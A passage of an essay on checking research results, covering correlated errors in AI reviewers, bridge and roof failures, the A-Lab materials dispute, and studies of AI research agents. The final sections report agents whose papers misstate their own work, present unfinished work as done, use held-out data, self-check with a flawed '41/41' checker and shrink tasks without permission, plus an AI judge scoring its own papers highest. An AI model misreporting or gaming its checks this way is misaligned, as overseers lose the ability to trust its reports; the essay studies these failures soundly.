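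In the 1986 experiment, a majority vote among three programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about a 17-fold improvement. The published rates imply that the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the failures had been independent. Assuming independence would therefore have greatly overstated the system's reliability.

### When the checkers are language models

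Cost was the main obstacle to N-version programming for decades, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the idea again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Language models have also made extra reviews of a paper cheap.

But the models that write these reviews may have more in common than the 27 students did. They learn from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from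 the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. This is worrying for AI-generated research, because the most capable model available is the obvious choice both to write a paper and to check it.

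Neither study measured whether two models overlook the same error in a research paper, which is a different task from answering a test question. Both also tested models from 2025 or earlier. As newer models make fewer mistakes, q falls, but Knight and Leveson's programs were also very reliable, and their failures still clustered on the same cases.

### Tests on papers with known errors

The direct way to test an AI reviewer is to give it papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, did this with 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the known errors, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reports to find each known error. Some of the other reports may have been real but unrecorded errors, but specialists who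 examined the models' output found misunderstandings typical of students.

The models also rarely found the same errors when they were run again. The study rightly treats this as a sign of unreliability, but the variation also means repeated runs could be useful. If o3's misses had been independent from run to run, eight runs together would have found about 85% of the errors. In practice the figure would be lower, because finding some errors probably required knowledge the model didn't have. Eight runs would also produce far more false alarms than one.

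A checker based on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, seems to have done much better. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that 83.2% of the problems the checker flagged were real and that it missed about 40% of real errors. The two systems faced different tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. When researchers ran the checker on papers from leading AI conferences and journals, it flagged at least one problem in 99.2% of them and an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half of the problems were mistakes in formulas or other mathematics. At NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences, 30.8% and 23.8% of papers respectively had an error that could change how a reader interprets the results.

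A checker that misses 40% of errors needs a second one, and how much the second helps depends on how correlated their misses are. Two such checkers would together miss 16% of errors if their misses were independent, and 28% if the correlation were 0.5. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models probably miss less, but people can't learn how correlated two models' misses are by testing each model separately.

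### Agents that rerun the experiments

Reviewers seldom have time to download a paper's data and run its code, but AI agents can do both. In July 2026 an American company used agents to try to reproduce the results of all 168 papers selected for talks at that year's ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. According to 程, 92 of the papers made at least five claims that the agents could check. In 34 of these papers, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the checkable claims, and in only eight did they reproduce more than 80%.

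The agents reproduced 40% or less of the claims in 58 of the 92 papers. The article opens with the statement that these 58 papers can't be reproduced, but many of their claims may be true. Some of the code lacked essential files or needed versions of other software that no longer worked together. Four papers relied on AI models that their owners had since withdrawn, so nobody will be able to repeat those experiments. An agent may also fail because it sets up the software wrongly. The audit is better evidence that papers come with too little material to check them than that their results are wrong.

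It did find some clear errors, though. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters. In the released model, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as much. Another paper included a table on how reliable an AI judge was, but the released code didn't contain that judge or any script that could have produced the table.

These findings don't depend much on the checking agent's opinion. Anyone can open the released model and count the parameters, and the answer will be the same even if the checking agent comes from the same company as the agent that wrote the paper. The risk of shared blind spots is much greater when the checking agent has to decide whether a comparison was fair or whether a test measures what the paper says it does. If both agents have learned to accept a popular but misleading test, rerunning it will reproduce the number without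 revealing the mistake.

Easy reruns are therefore a large gain for claims that can be checked against a file or by running a program. There were few such checks before, so even an agent that fails often will find errors that human reviewers would have missed. But readers may mistake a successful rerun, or the approval of five AI reviewers, for an endorsement of the whole paper.

### Making a second AI check independent

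Checking a result with a model from another company helps a little, but checking it against different evidence helps more. If a research agent reports the best of 40 versions of a useless training method, five AI reviewers that read the paper will all see the same consistent numbers. An agent that tests the reported version on new questions will probably find no improvement, even if it runs on the same model as the original agent, because those questions weren't used to select that version.

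The second checker should also see as little as possible of the first one's work. Eigner and colleagues propose fixing the list of claims before any check begins, so that nobody can quietly replace a difficult claim with an easier one. Each tool must start from the claim as written and may not translate another tool's code, because a translation could copy a misreading into every check. Their auditor, which may be another AI system, gets the claims, the source and the finished artefacts, but not the reasoning of the system that produced the artefacts. The list of claims should come from the paper or a person, not from the agent under review.

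Eigner and colleagues also want the tools to be trusted for different reasons. A formal proof and a numerical simulation, for example, are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. They admit that they are assuming this, since programs written separately are known to fail together. Even tools that fail independently will agree if they are all given the same misreading of the claim.

An auditor can expose a weak check by changing a single assumption, number or piece of data that ought to matter and running the check again. Suppose a script is meant to confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure. If it still reports success after the auditor shuffles which patients received the drug, it wasn't using that information.

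Brosnan's advice to make two passes suggests giving AI checkers different jobs. One agent could rerun the code without seeing the paper's conclusions, so it has no target number to adjust its work towards. Another could read the description of the experiment without the results and identify what might go wrong with the design. Each would miss problems the other is assigned to find, but this division is better than two general reviews by agents that both concentrate on the tables.

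People can also measure how independent two checkers are by planting errors in a set of papers and giving the papers to both. If there are 200 planted errors and each checker misses 20, with 11 missed by both, then each has a miss rate of 10% and both miss the same 5.5%. The correlation between their misses is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5. This result applies only to errors like the planted ones, so it doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

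## Testing the real thing: the Millennium Bridge and an automated laboratory

Two models can agree because they share a mistake. A load test avoids this problem by testing the structure itself. The Toronto engineers loaded their slab until it broke, which told them its strength. Most bridges have to stay usable after a test, so in an ordinary load test engineers stop at a chosen load and check whether the bridge recovers once they remove it. A pass shows only that the bridge is stronger than that load.

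Some research claims allow a similar test. If an AI system predicts that a new material can exist, someone can try to make it.

### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose an engineer expects, from experience of similar structures, that a structure's strength will average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and suppose the heaviest load in its lifetime will average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The units don't matter. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and neither affects the other. The structure fails if the load exceeds the strength.

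The margin, strength minus load, averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18. The structure fails when the margin drops below zero, about 2.8 standard deviations below average. The chance of that is about 0.0028, or 1 in 360.

Now suppose the structure survives a test load of 80. Its strength can't be below 80, which rules out the weakest 9% of possible strengths, where almost all of the risk lay. To find the remaining risk, the engineer multiplies the probability of each strength above 80 by the probability of a load that exceeds it, adds up the results, and divides by 0.91, the chance of passing the test. The remaining risk is about 0.00006, or 1 in 17,000.

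This improvement of nearly 50-fold assumes that the test resembles the real load, does no damage, and gives a result that people read correctly. The same method shows what happens when one of these assumptions is wrong:

| Situation | Chance of failure in use |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.0028 |
| The structure survives a test load of 80 | 0.00006 |
| The structure survives a test load of only 50 | 0.0025 |
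| The gauge showed 80, but the test load was 60 | 0.0016 |
| The test load was 80, but it took away 20% of the strength | 0.008 |
| The test load was 80, but the real load averages 80, not 50 | 0.07 |

A test at the average load proves little, because almost any structure would survive it. A test that damages the structure leaves it nearly three times as likely to fail as if it had not been tested. But the worst result comes from a mistake about the load, which more careful testing of the strength would not correct.

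### A load missing from the codes

London's Millennium Bridge is a footbridge across the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and Tate Modern. Its suspension cables are unusually flat, rising only 2.3 metres over a centre span of 144 metres. The engineering firm Arup designed it with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. It opened on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two of Arup's engineers, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once.

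When large groups crossed, the deck swayed from side to side until people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* puts the movement at 100 millimetres each way, and Taylor's *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge* gives a peak sideways acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. These figures are consistent. A deck that sways a distance A to each side, f times a second, has a peak acceleration of (2πf)²A. The south span swayed about 0.77 times a second, so 100 millimetres gives 2.3 metres per second squared, or 0.24 g. Stewards let fewer people on the next day, but the swaying kept coming back, and the bridge closed on 12 June.

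The design had already passed more checking than most structures get. *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, a statement from the design team during the closure, explains that two separate teams at Arup had analysed it and that another firm, Mott MacDonald, had analysed it independently. The engineers now repeated these checks and compared the results with measurements from the finished bridge. Apart from the swaying, the bridge behaved as they had predicted, with only small differences that couldn't explain the movement.

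At Sleipner, the designers knew the load but miscalculated the force it produced. The Millennium Bridge engineers seem to have calculated correctly but left out one load. Their design met or exceeded every applicable code, but the codes didn't cover this kind of movement. Three independent analyses didn't catch the omission because all three teams relied on what the profession then knew about crowds.

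A person walking at a normal pace takes about two steps a second and pushes the ground slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so the sideways push repeats about once a second. Engineers knew this, but the sideways push is only about a tenth of the vertical one, and they assumed that the pushes of people walking out of step would mostly cancel out. They don't cancel out on a deck that moves sideways, because people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and on average these adjustments push the deck further in the direction it is already moving.

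A few engineers had seen this before. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) lists about 30 affected bridges, with evidence going back to a German footbridge in 1972. Ingenia mentions 1975 footage of the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge of conventional design, swaying under a crowd of demonstrators. Most bridge designers didn't know of these reports, and none of the reports gave the size of the force, so a designer who found one still couldn't have calculated the effect.

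### People as the test load

An ordinary load test would have missed the problem too. Two thousand people weigh about 150 tonnes, but engineers could have put 150 tonnes of sandbags on the deck without seeing it sway. After the closure, they did use a mechanical shaker, which can measure how stiff the bridge is and how quickly its movements die away. But a shaker pushes at a rhythm set by its operator, so it can't reproduce the way pedestrians change their steps when the deck moves.

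Arup therefore tested people. Volunteers walked over moving surfaces in laboratories at Imperial College and Southampton University, and in July 2000 a crowd of 100 walked across the bridge itself. The engineers worked out the sideways force from the bridge's measured movement and found a simple relationship:

F = kV

F is the average sideways force from one walker, V is the sideways speed of the deck, and k is a constant. *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, a 2004 paper by the Arup engineers Low and Burnton, gives k as 300 newtons for each metre per second. When the deck moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second, each walker adds about 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-litre carton of milk.

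This relationship explains why the swaying started so suddenly. The energy that a walker adds each second is force times speed, or kV². Damping, the friction and other losses that make a swinging structure come to rest, removes energy in proportion to V² as well. If the sway doubles, both quantities become four times as large, so the size of the sway doesn't determine which of them wins. The number of walkers does. Below a critical number any swaying dies away, and above it the swaying grows until people can no longer walk normally. Low and Burnton give the critical number as

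N = 4πcfM / (μk)

where c is the damping, f is the frequency of the sway, M is the effective mass of the moving span, and μ allows for where along the span people are walking. Damping is measured as a fraction of the amount that would bring the deck to rest without any swinging at all.

A later test on the bridge showed directly that the deck begins to sway strongly once enough people are walking on it. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) describes how company employees joined the walk a group at a time while an instrument recorded the deck's sideways acceleration. The deck stayed fairly quiet and then began to sway strongly, and the organisers quickly cleared it. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016) puts the threshold at about 165 walkers. The bridge had held as many as 2,000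 people on its opening day.

A smaller crowd could have crossed every day for years without revealing the problem. Ingenia concludes that a bridge's good performance below the critical number is no guide to how it will behave above it. Low and Burnton report that even above the critical number, the swaying did not always begin immediately, as if it needed a trigger such as a gust of wind. Suppose a crowd above the critical number makes a bridge sway on one crossing in five. Four crossings in a row would then all be steady 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time, and engineers relying on them would wrongly pass the bridge.

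Once engineers knew what to look for, they could run the right test before a bridge opened. For a footbridge at Singapore's Changi Airport, Arup's formula gave a critical number of about 145 pedestrians. The engineers had 150 people walk round and round on it, and the sideways movement grew until they told everyone to stop.

### Dampers, and a crowd of 2,000

Arup could have stopped the swaying by making the bridge stiffer, so that it swayed too fast for walkers' steps to reinforce the motion. The centre span's slowest sway, at 0.49 cycles a second, would have had to be almost three times as fast. Frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so the span would have needed about nine times its original stiffness, and more to offset the weight of the extra steel. Arup chose to add damping instead.

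They installed 37 fluid dampers, which work like the shock absorbers in a car, and added weights on springs to control vertical movement as a precaution. These raised the damping from about 0.5% to about 20%. Because the critical number is proportional to damping, it rose about 40-fold.

The engineers tried a small version first. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Three hundred test Millennium Bridge solution* (2000) reports that tests with a mechanical shaker had already shown the predicted damping before 300 Arup staff walked across the prototype in December 2000. The shaker tests were useful because they measured the damping, which the formula needs. That value can show that the bridge is safe from swaying even if nothing triggers swaying during the test.

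For the full test, on the evening of 30 January 2002, organisers recruited 2,000 office workers to walk across the bridge. The crowd crossed three times at controlled speeds. Before the fourth crossing, the organisers announced that there was food on the other side, first come, first served, and let people walk as they liked. Taylor reports a peak acceleration of 0.006 g, about a fortieth of the opening-day figure. Taylor's company made the dampers, but Arup also found that the dampers had solved the problem. The bridge reopened on 22 February.

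This test came much closer to the real load than sandbags would have. The crowd was as dense as the one on the opening day, about 1.5 people per square metre, and the last crossing was deliberately disorderly. That density was still below the 2 people per square metre that the engineers had designed for. Taylor describes 1.5 as the maximum for the structure, but in Arup's earlier tests crowding reduced the push only above about 1.8, so a slightly denser crowd might have been a harder test.

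The repair worked even though researchers later revised the explanation for the swaying, because Arup chose the dampers based on the measured force rather than a theory of why people produce it. Arup's engineers thought that the swaying began when some people happened to step together, and that others then fell into step with the bridge. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues argue that walkers don't need to be in step, because each person's efforts to keep their balance add energy on average, and that any falling into step comes afterwards. In the best study they found, only about 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested something similar four days after the opening.

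### Forty-one materials in seventeen days

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is an automated laboratory for making inorganic powders like those used in battery electrodes. AI models propose a recipe based on published ones, robots weigh and mix the ingredients and heat them in a furnace, and another robot takes the product to an X-ray machine. If the recipe fails, the software proposes a better one. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 that computer calculations had predicted to be stable.

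Making a predicted material tests the AI's prediction only if someone can tell whether the material formed, and nobody can see which crystal is in a crucible of powder. The A-Lab identified its products with X-rays, which scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and come out strongly at certain angles, giving a pattern of peaks. Its software compared the measured pattern with patterns calculated for the target and for known materials, then adjusted a model of the crystal until the model's pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. A run counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product by weight.

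In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They checked each pattern and found at least one of four problems with 35 of the 36 materials that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. For 18, the model fitted the measured pattern very badly, often missing strong peaks. For eight, the fit used a different crystal structure from the one predicted. Three were already in the standard database of known crystals. The most common problem, which affected 24, was that the data gave no evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order.

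The difference is like that between a normal chessboard, where black and white squares alternate, and a board with the same 32 black and 32 white squares in random positions. The calculations behind the predictions put each element in its own fixed positions, because they can't represent a position that holds magnesium in one part of the crystal and nickel in another. Real crystals often have the random arrangement, and chemists had already made many of the predicted compounds in that form.

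One of the A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how a chemist can tell an ordered crystal from a random mixture. (A person had to regrind and reheat this sample before it counted as a success.) The ordered crystal would produce extra peaks, including one at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern doesn't have them. Leeman and colleagues then used the size of the crystal's repeating unit, which is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In a random mixture, the size falls between these two values in proportion to the amount of each oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which is (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172), or about 26%, of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. The recipe had one part nickel to three parts magnesium, or 25% nickel, which is very close. The sample was almost certainly a random mixture of two common oxides, which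 chemists have studied for many years.

### When the measurement can't tell

For some targets, even a perfect X-ray pattern would not have shown whether the A-Lab had made the intended compound. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 of them, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the pattern. The A-Lab reported a new compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen whose predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a known material, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

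Some invented numbers show how little a match is worth in such a case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a powder is the new ordered material and an 80% chance that it is the known one. The software accepts the pattern as a match 95% of the time if the material is new and 90% of the time if it isn't. After a match, the chance that the material is new is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 21%

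The test has barely changed the chance, for the same reason that a load of 50 was weak evidence about a structure with an expected strength of 100. If the known material would pass a different measurement only 5% of the time, a match on that measurement would raise the chance to 83%.

Leeman and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports a new material to show that known materials can't explain the data equally well, whereas the A-Lab's software looked mainly for evidence of its target. They also note that many scientific societies require a separate measurement of which elements a new material contains. That measurement averages over the whole sample, so it can mislead when the sample is a mixture. Half of a sample that the A-Lab counted as a success could be something other than the target.

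They didn't have the original measurements and reanalyzed data reconstructed from the published graphs, so they don't present their own fits as final. But a missing peak is visible even in a graph, and the comparison with known materials doesn't depend on small details of the fit.

### The correction

The A-Lab team formally replied more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper's title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, omits the word "novel".

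The team also reread all the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked this work. Szymanski and colleagues removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 of the 40 but couldn't settle the other four from X-rays alone. The success rate is now 63%, down from 71%.

Much of the difference between the two groups' numbers comes from what they count. In the corrected paper, the A-Lab team counts a synthesis as successful whether the atoms are in the predicted order or partly random. Leeman and colleagues treat the random version as a known material, so Mg₃NiO₄ is a success by the team's standard and a rediscovery by theirs. The groups also disagree about some of the fits. For 18 materials, Leeman and colleagues considered the published fit too poor to show what the A-Lab had made, whereas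 the team reports that in all 36 confirmed cases only a model that includes the target fits the data.

A laboratory running mostly by itself made 36 compounds, most of those on its list, and 30 of them came from recipes that AI models had based on published ones. That is still a useful result about automation, but the claim that attracted attention in 2023, that the laboratory had discovered dozens of materials in under three weeks, no longer holds. This is partly because the software made mistakes, and partly because people chose to define "new" as absent from a database that leaves out many known materials, especially those with random arrangements of atoms. Three of the compounds had also entered the database after the copy used to choose the targets was made but before the paper was published.

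### How laboratories confirm results now

The corrected A-Lab paper separates two uses of the X-ray data. During the experiments, software reads each pattern and uses the result to choose the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues consider the software generally reliable at identifying a sample's main ingredient, but not at sorting out mixtures. People refit the patterns before any compound is listed as made. This division of labour is sensible because an error in the published list can mislead everyone who uses it, while a misreading during the experiments wastes a few hours of furnace time. Only about 30% of the 353 recipes worked anyway.

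Other laboratories are adding instruments. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* reports that most automated laboratories still judge a reaction by one built-in technique, while chemists working by hand rarely rely on a single measurement. It describes mobile robots that carry samples around an ordinary laboratory and use several of its instruments, much as a person would. A second technique helps most when it depends on a different property of the material, since two X-ray machines would both confuse tin with antimony.

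Confirmation is also slow compared with prediction. Google DeepMind's GNoME project alone predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals. At the A-Lab's rate of 36 confirmed compounds in 17 days, or about 770 a year, one laboratory would need more than 2,800 years to make them all. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, puts the number of AI-identified materials made so far at only several hundred. Laboratory tests can settle claims that matter enough to justify the effort, but most predictions will remain untested.

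### Before the test starts

Suppose a research agent reports that a new coating halves the corrosion of steel ships. Before the coating is tested, the agent has to state what it is being compared with, over what period, and what result would count against the claim. If the agent can decide after the test what "halves" refers to, almost any result will support the claim. The A-Lab's critics and creators disagreed for two years partly because the original paper did not clearly define "new".

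The test conditions should reflect how ships are used. Two days in a tank of still fresh water would be like the sandbags on the Millennium Bridge, because it leaves out salt, waves, barnacles and long exposure. Someone who knows ships should choose the conditions and look for old reports of coatings that failed. An AI system could help find these reports, since it can read far more of them than a person can. But if the same agent invents the coating and designs the test, it will probably leave out of the test anything it overlooked when inventing the coating.

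Readers need to know what else could have produced the result. The coated plates might have rusted less because the new coating was thicker than the old one, or because someone cleaned the steel more thoroughly first. Comparing them with plates that have the old coating, equally thick and on equally clean steel, would control for both. Ideally, the person who measures the rust doesn't know which plates are which. They should also keep the plates so that another laboratory can measure them again with a different instrument.

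Research done entirely on computers can meet the same conditions with a held-out test if the test includes the situations that matter. A benchmark score doesn't guarantee that it does. Other claims, such as how an AI system will behave once millions of people depend on it, may be impossible to test adequately before the system is in use. The coating can be tested, though slowly, and a shipowner can start with one hull.

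## Warning signs set aside: Hartford, Miami and 135 AI-written papers

After a load test ends, the structure keeps carrying weight, and it may sag or crack in ways that contradict the calculation. The engineers' fourth check was to watch for such signs. This takes little effort, but it only works if someone acts on what they see. In Hartford and Miami, people reported clear warnings to the designers, who explained them away.

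### A roof that sagged twice as far as predicted

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum in Connecticut was a 91-by-110-metre steel frame on four legs. Its engineers chose an unusual design to save money and relied on a computer analysis to show it was safe. The analysis predicted that the middle would sag 330 millimetres.

*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) says inspectors reported excessive sagging while the frame was still on the ground. Once it was jacked into place, it sagged twice as far as predicted. According to Engineers Ireland's *Computers and engineering failure*, the designers replied that they expected such differences because their calculations used simplifying assumptions. Then the outside panels wouldn't fit the distorted frame. The project manager told the subcontractor to deal with the problem or be held responsible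 for the delay, so workers cut some supports and remade others.

The roof fell under heavy snow on 18 January 1978, hours after 5,000 basketball fans had left. The city's investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates, found that the computer model omitted some bracing members, so it could not show that parts of the frame would buckle. A construction photograph showed two bowed members. The frame also weighed 28% more than the engineers had assumed, but that should have increased the sag by about 28%, not 100%.

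### Cracks forty times too wide

*Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) is the official account of the Miami collapse by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On 24 February 2018, workers heard a loud crack as they removed the temporary supports from a concrete footbridge for Florida International University. On 10 March, they set the 53-metre span over a busy road and released the tension in steel rods inside one of its sloping members. Existing cracks at the foot of that member then grew.

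Two days later the contractor sent photographs to the designer, FIGG, and called some of the cracks large and of concern. They were more than 40 times as wide as the 0.4 millimetres that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG answered that the cracks were not a safety issue, and repeated this on 15 March to the contractor, the inspectors, the university and the state.

FIGG's design calculations had put the force on the cracked joint at little more than half its true value and overestimated the joint's strength. One of the firm's four computer models had given a larger force, but the designers used the results of two others. To reverse the cracking, FIGG had the rods tightened again. Because the rods sloped at about 32 degrees, they pushed the joint sideways 1.6 times as hard as they clamped it down. Nobody had closed the road, and the span fell just after the crew had tightened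 the rods, killing six people.

FIGG rejected a separate federal report on the collapse as factually inaccurate, according to ENR's *OSHA Investigation Slams FIGG for FIU Bridge Collapse*. But in both cities, the people who were worried asked the firm whose calculation was in doubt. The firm's answer prevailed because it knew the structure best, but it also had the most reason to trust the calculation.

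### Fifteen problems with no known answer

Research agents leave signs of trouble too, mostly in files that a reader of the paper never opens. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines these files for 135 papers, 15 from each of nine agents.

Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 papers of their own. For each paper, they proposed a follow-up that nobody had published and set the conditions it had to meet. One scientist wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer fails. Another wanted a way to choose measurements so that an unknown function could be reconstructed faster than with two existing methods. About half the problems were exploratory, so the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

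All the experiments ran on computers. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, had internet access and no time limit, and could read every condition in advance. Whenever an agent stopped, the organisers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. Each paper took about 14 hours to produce.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then compared each paper with its code and execution logs and answered a list of questions under three headings. A paper passed on integrity if it described the work truthfully, on completeness if it came with everything the task required, and on sufficiency if it met the scientist's conditions for success. A paper that failed any question failed that heading. The judge graded every paper four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

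None of the 135 papers passed under all three headings, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one was complete, and no paper met every condition its scientist had set. The integrity failures had these causes (many papers had several):

| Fault | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code disagree | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper presents unfinished work as done | 68 |
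| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method it compares itself with | 15 |
| Results typed into the code appear as computed | 2 |

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reread the judge's 540 written verdicts and give typical examples. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the log recorded 320. Another reported ten repetitions, but the agent had run only nine. A third described a term in its equations that the final simulation never used. One missing repetition out of ten would seldom overturn a conclusion, but a missing term might, and a reader who has only the paper doesn't know that either is missing.

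### Forty-one out of forty-one

Agents test their own work, and better tests would have caught many of these faults. Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs, drawn at random from 105 of the 135. In 58 of them, the agent judged its own work too leniently, either by taking a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement or by accepting a result despite evidence against it.

In one example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (functions that its algorithm depends on) at two settings, 6 and 7, for eight runs in all. But the program that launched the experiments listed these families only at setting 7, so four of the planned runs never started. The agent then wrote another program to check that every run had finished. This checker took its list of expected runs from the launcher, not the plan. It found results for all 41 runs on that list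 and reported "41/41".

The agent needed to know whether every planned run had finished, but its checker tested only whether every run on the launcher's list had finished. The checker would have exposed a run that started and crashed, but it could not have found a planned run that was missing from the list. If the rest of the plan was on the list, the correct answer was 41 out of 45.

The checker and the launcher had exactly the same error, which is an extreme case of correlated errors. Sleipner's designers had the same problem when their software determined which places they would check by hand. The agent's later self-reviews didn't help because it kept relying on its checker. Someone with the plan could have found the gap in a minute by counting the results, because four families at two settings should give eight and there were only four.

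In 34 of the runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on, which is closer to what happened in Hartford and Miami. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a model of the forces between atoms. Its method beat the existing one when part of the data was set aside for testing, but did worse when it was fitted to all the data. It also needed too much training data and did worse on all three other metals. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote its paper around these results.

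Unlike Hartford's engineers, this agent reported the shortfalls, and a scientist whose idea fails may reasonably publish the failure. Lee and colleagues object that the agent stopped pursuing its assigned goal. That is a fair complaint about an agent that is supposed to complete a task, but abandoning the goal is not a sign of dishonesty. The agent also made the task smaller without permission in 21 cases, some of them in the same runs, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

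### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that weren't results. Of the other 211, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. But 47 of the 53 were in the files, attached to a different experiment, measure or run, which suggests that the agent had not made them up. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that this was true of 81% of the numbers without a proper source.

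Some of the mix-ups are easy to recognise. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method when that score came from the method used for comparison. A third reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

People make such mistakes too. *Into the Unknown* describes GPT-5.6 Sol in one passage as the only agent with papers that pass the integrity check, but the main results list three. A figure in the same part of the paper covers 105 papers, seven agents' worth, so the claim was probably true of an earlier draft.

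If mix-ups are the main problem, better record-keeping would fix much of it, such as a program that copies results straight from the files into the paper. But the 47 matches are weaker evidence against invention than they seem. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so almost any number will match something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this by deliberately adding seven to the last decimal place of reported numbers to make them wrong, then searching again. About 88% of the altered numbers still occurred somewhere in the files, or 72% when the search left out bulk data.

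If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, between 38 and 47 of them would probably have matched something anyway. For example, one paper's figure of 1.57 for extra quantum operations matched only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The recognisable mix-ups show that misattribution happens, but we can't tell from the count how much rarer invention is.

A useful check has to find out where a number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that uses no language model. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words in the entry's label and file name. The score is

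s / √(u × p)

where p is the number of different words around the number in the paper, s is how many of them also appear with the entry, and u is the number of different words in the two places together. The checker then repeats the search for ten nearby values. For a reported 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten neighbours.

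For instance, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and an output file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, more than any neighbour, so the checker certified it. Another reported result, 0.1000, matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of these (92%) had a proper source. But it certifies only about a third of properly sourced numbers, so most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are properly sourced too. A missing certificate is a reason to look more closely, but not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker certified seven.

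### The judge was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers, including the 15 it wrote, and its own scored best. The last column of this table gives the average share of a paper's numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certified. It covers the 99 papers where the checker could run and found numbers to check.

| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Papers that passed all of them (of 15) | Papers that passed at least 90% | Numbers certified |
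|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 | 13 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 | 9 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 | 9 | 63% |
| The other six | 54–67% | 0 | 0 | 8–17% |

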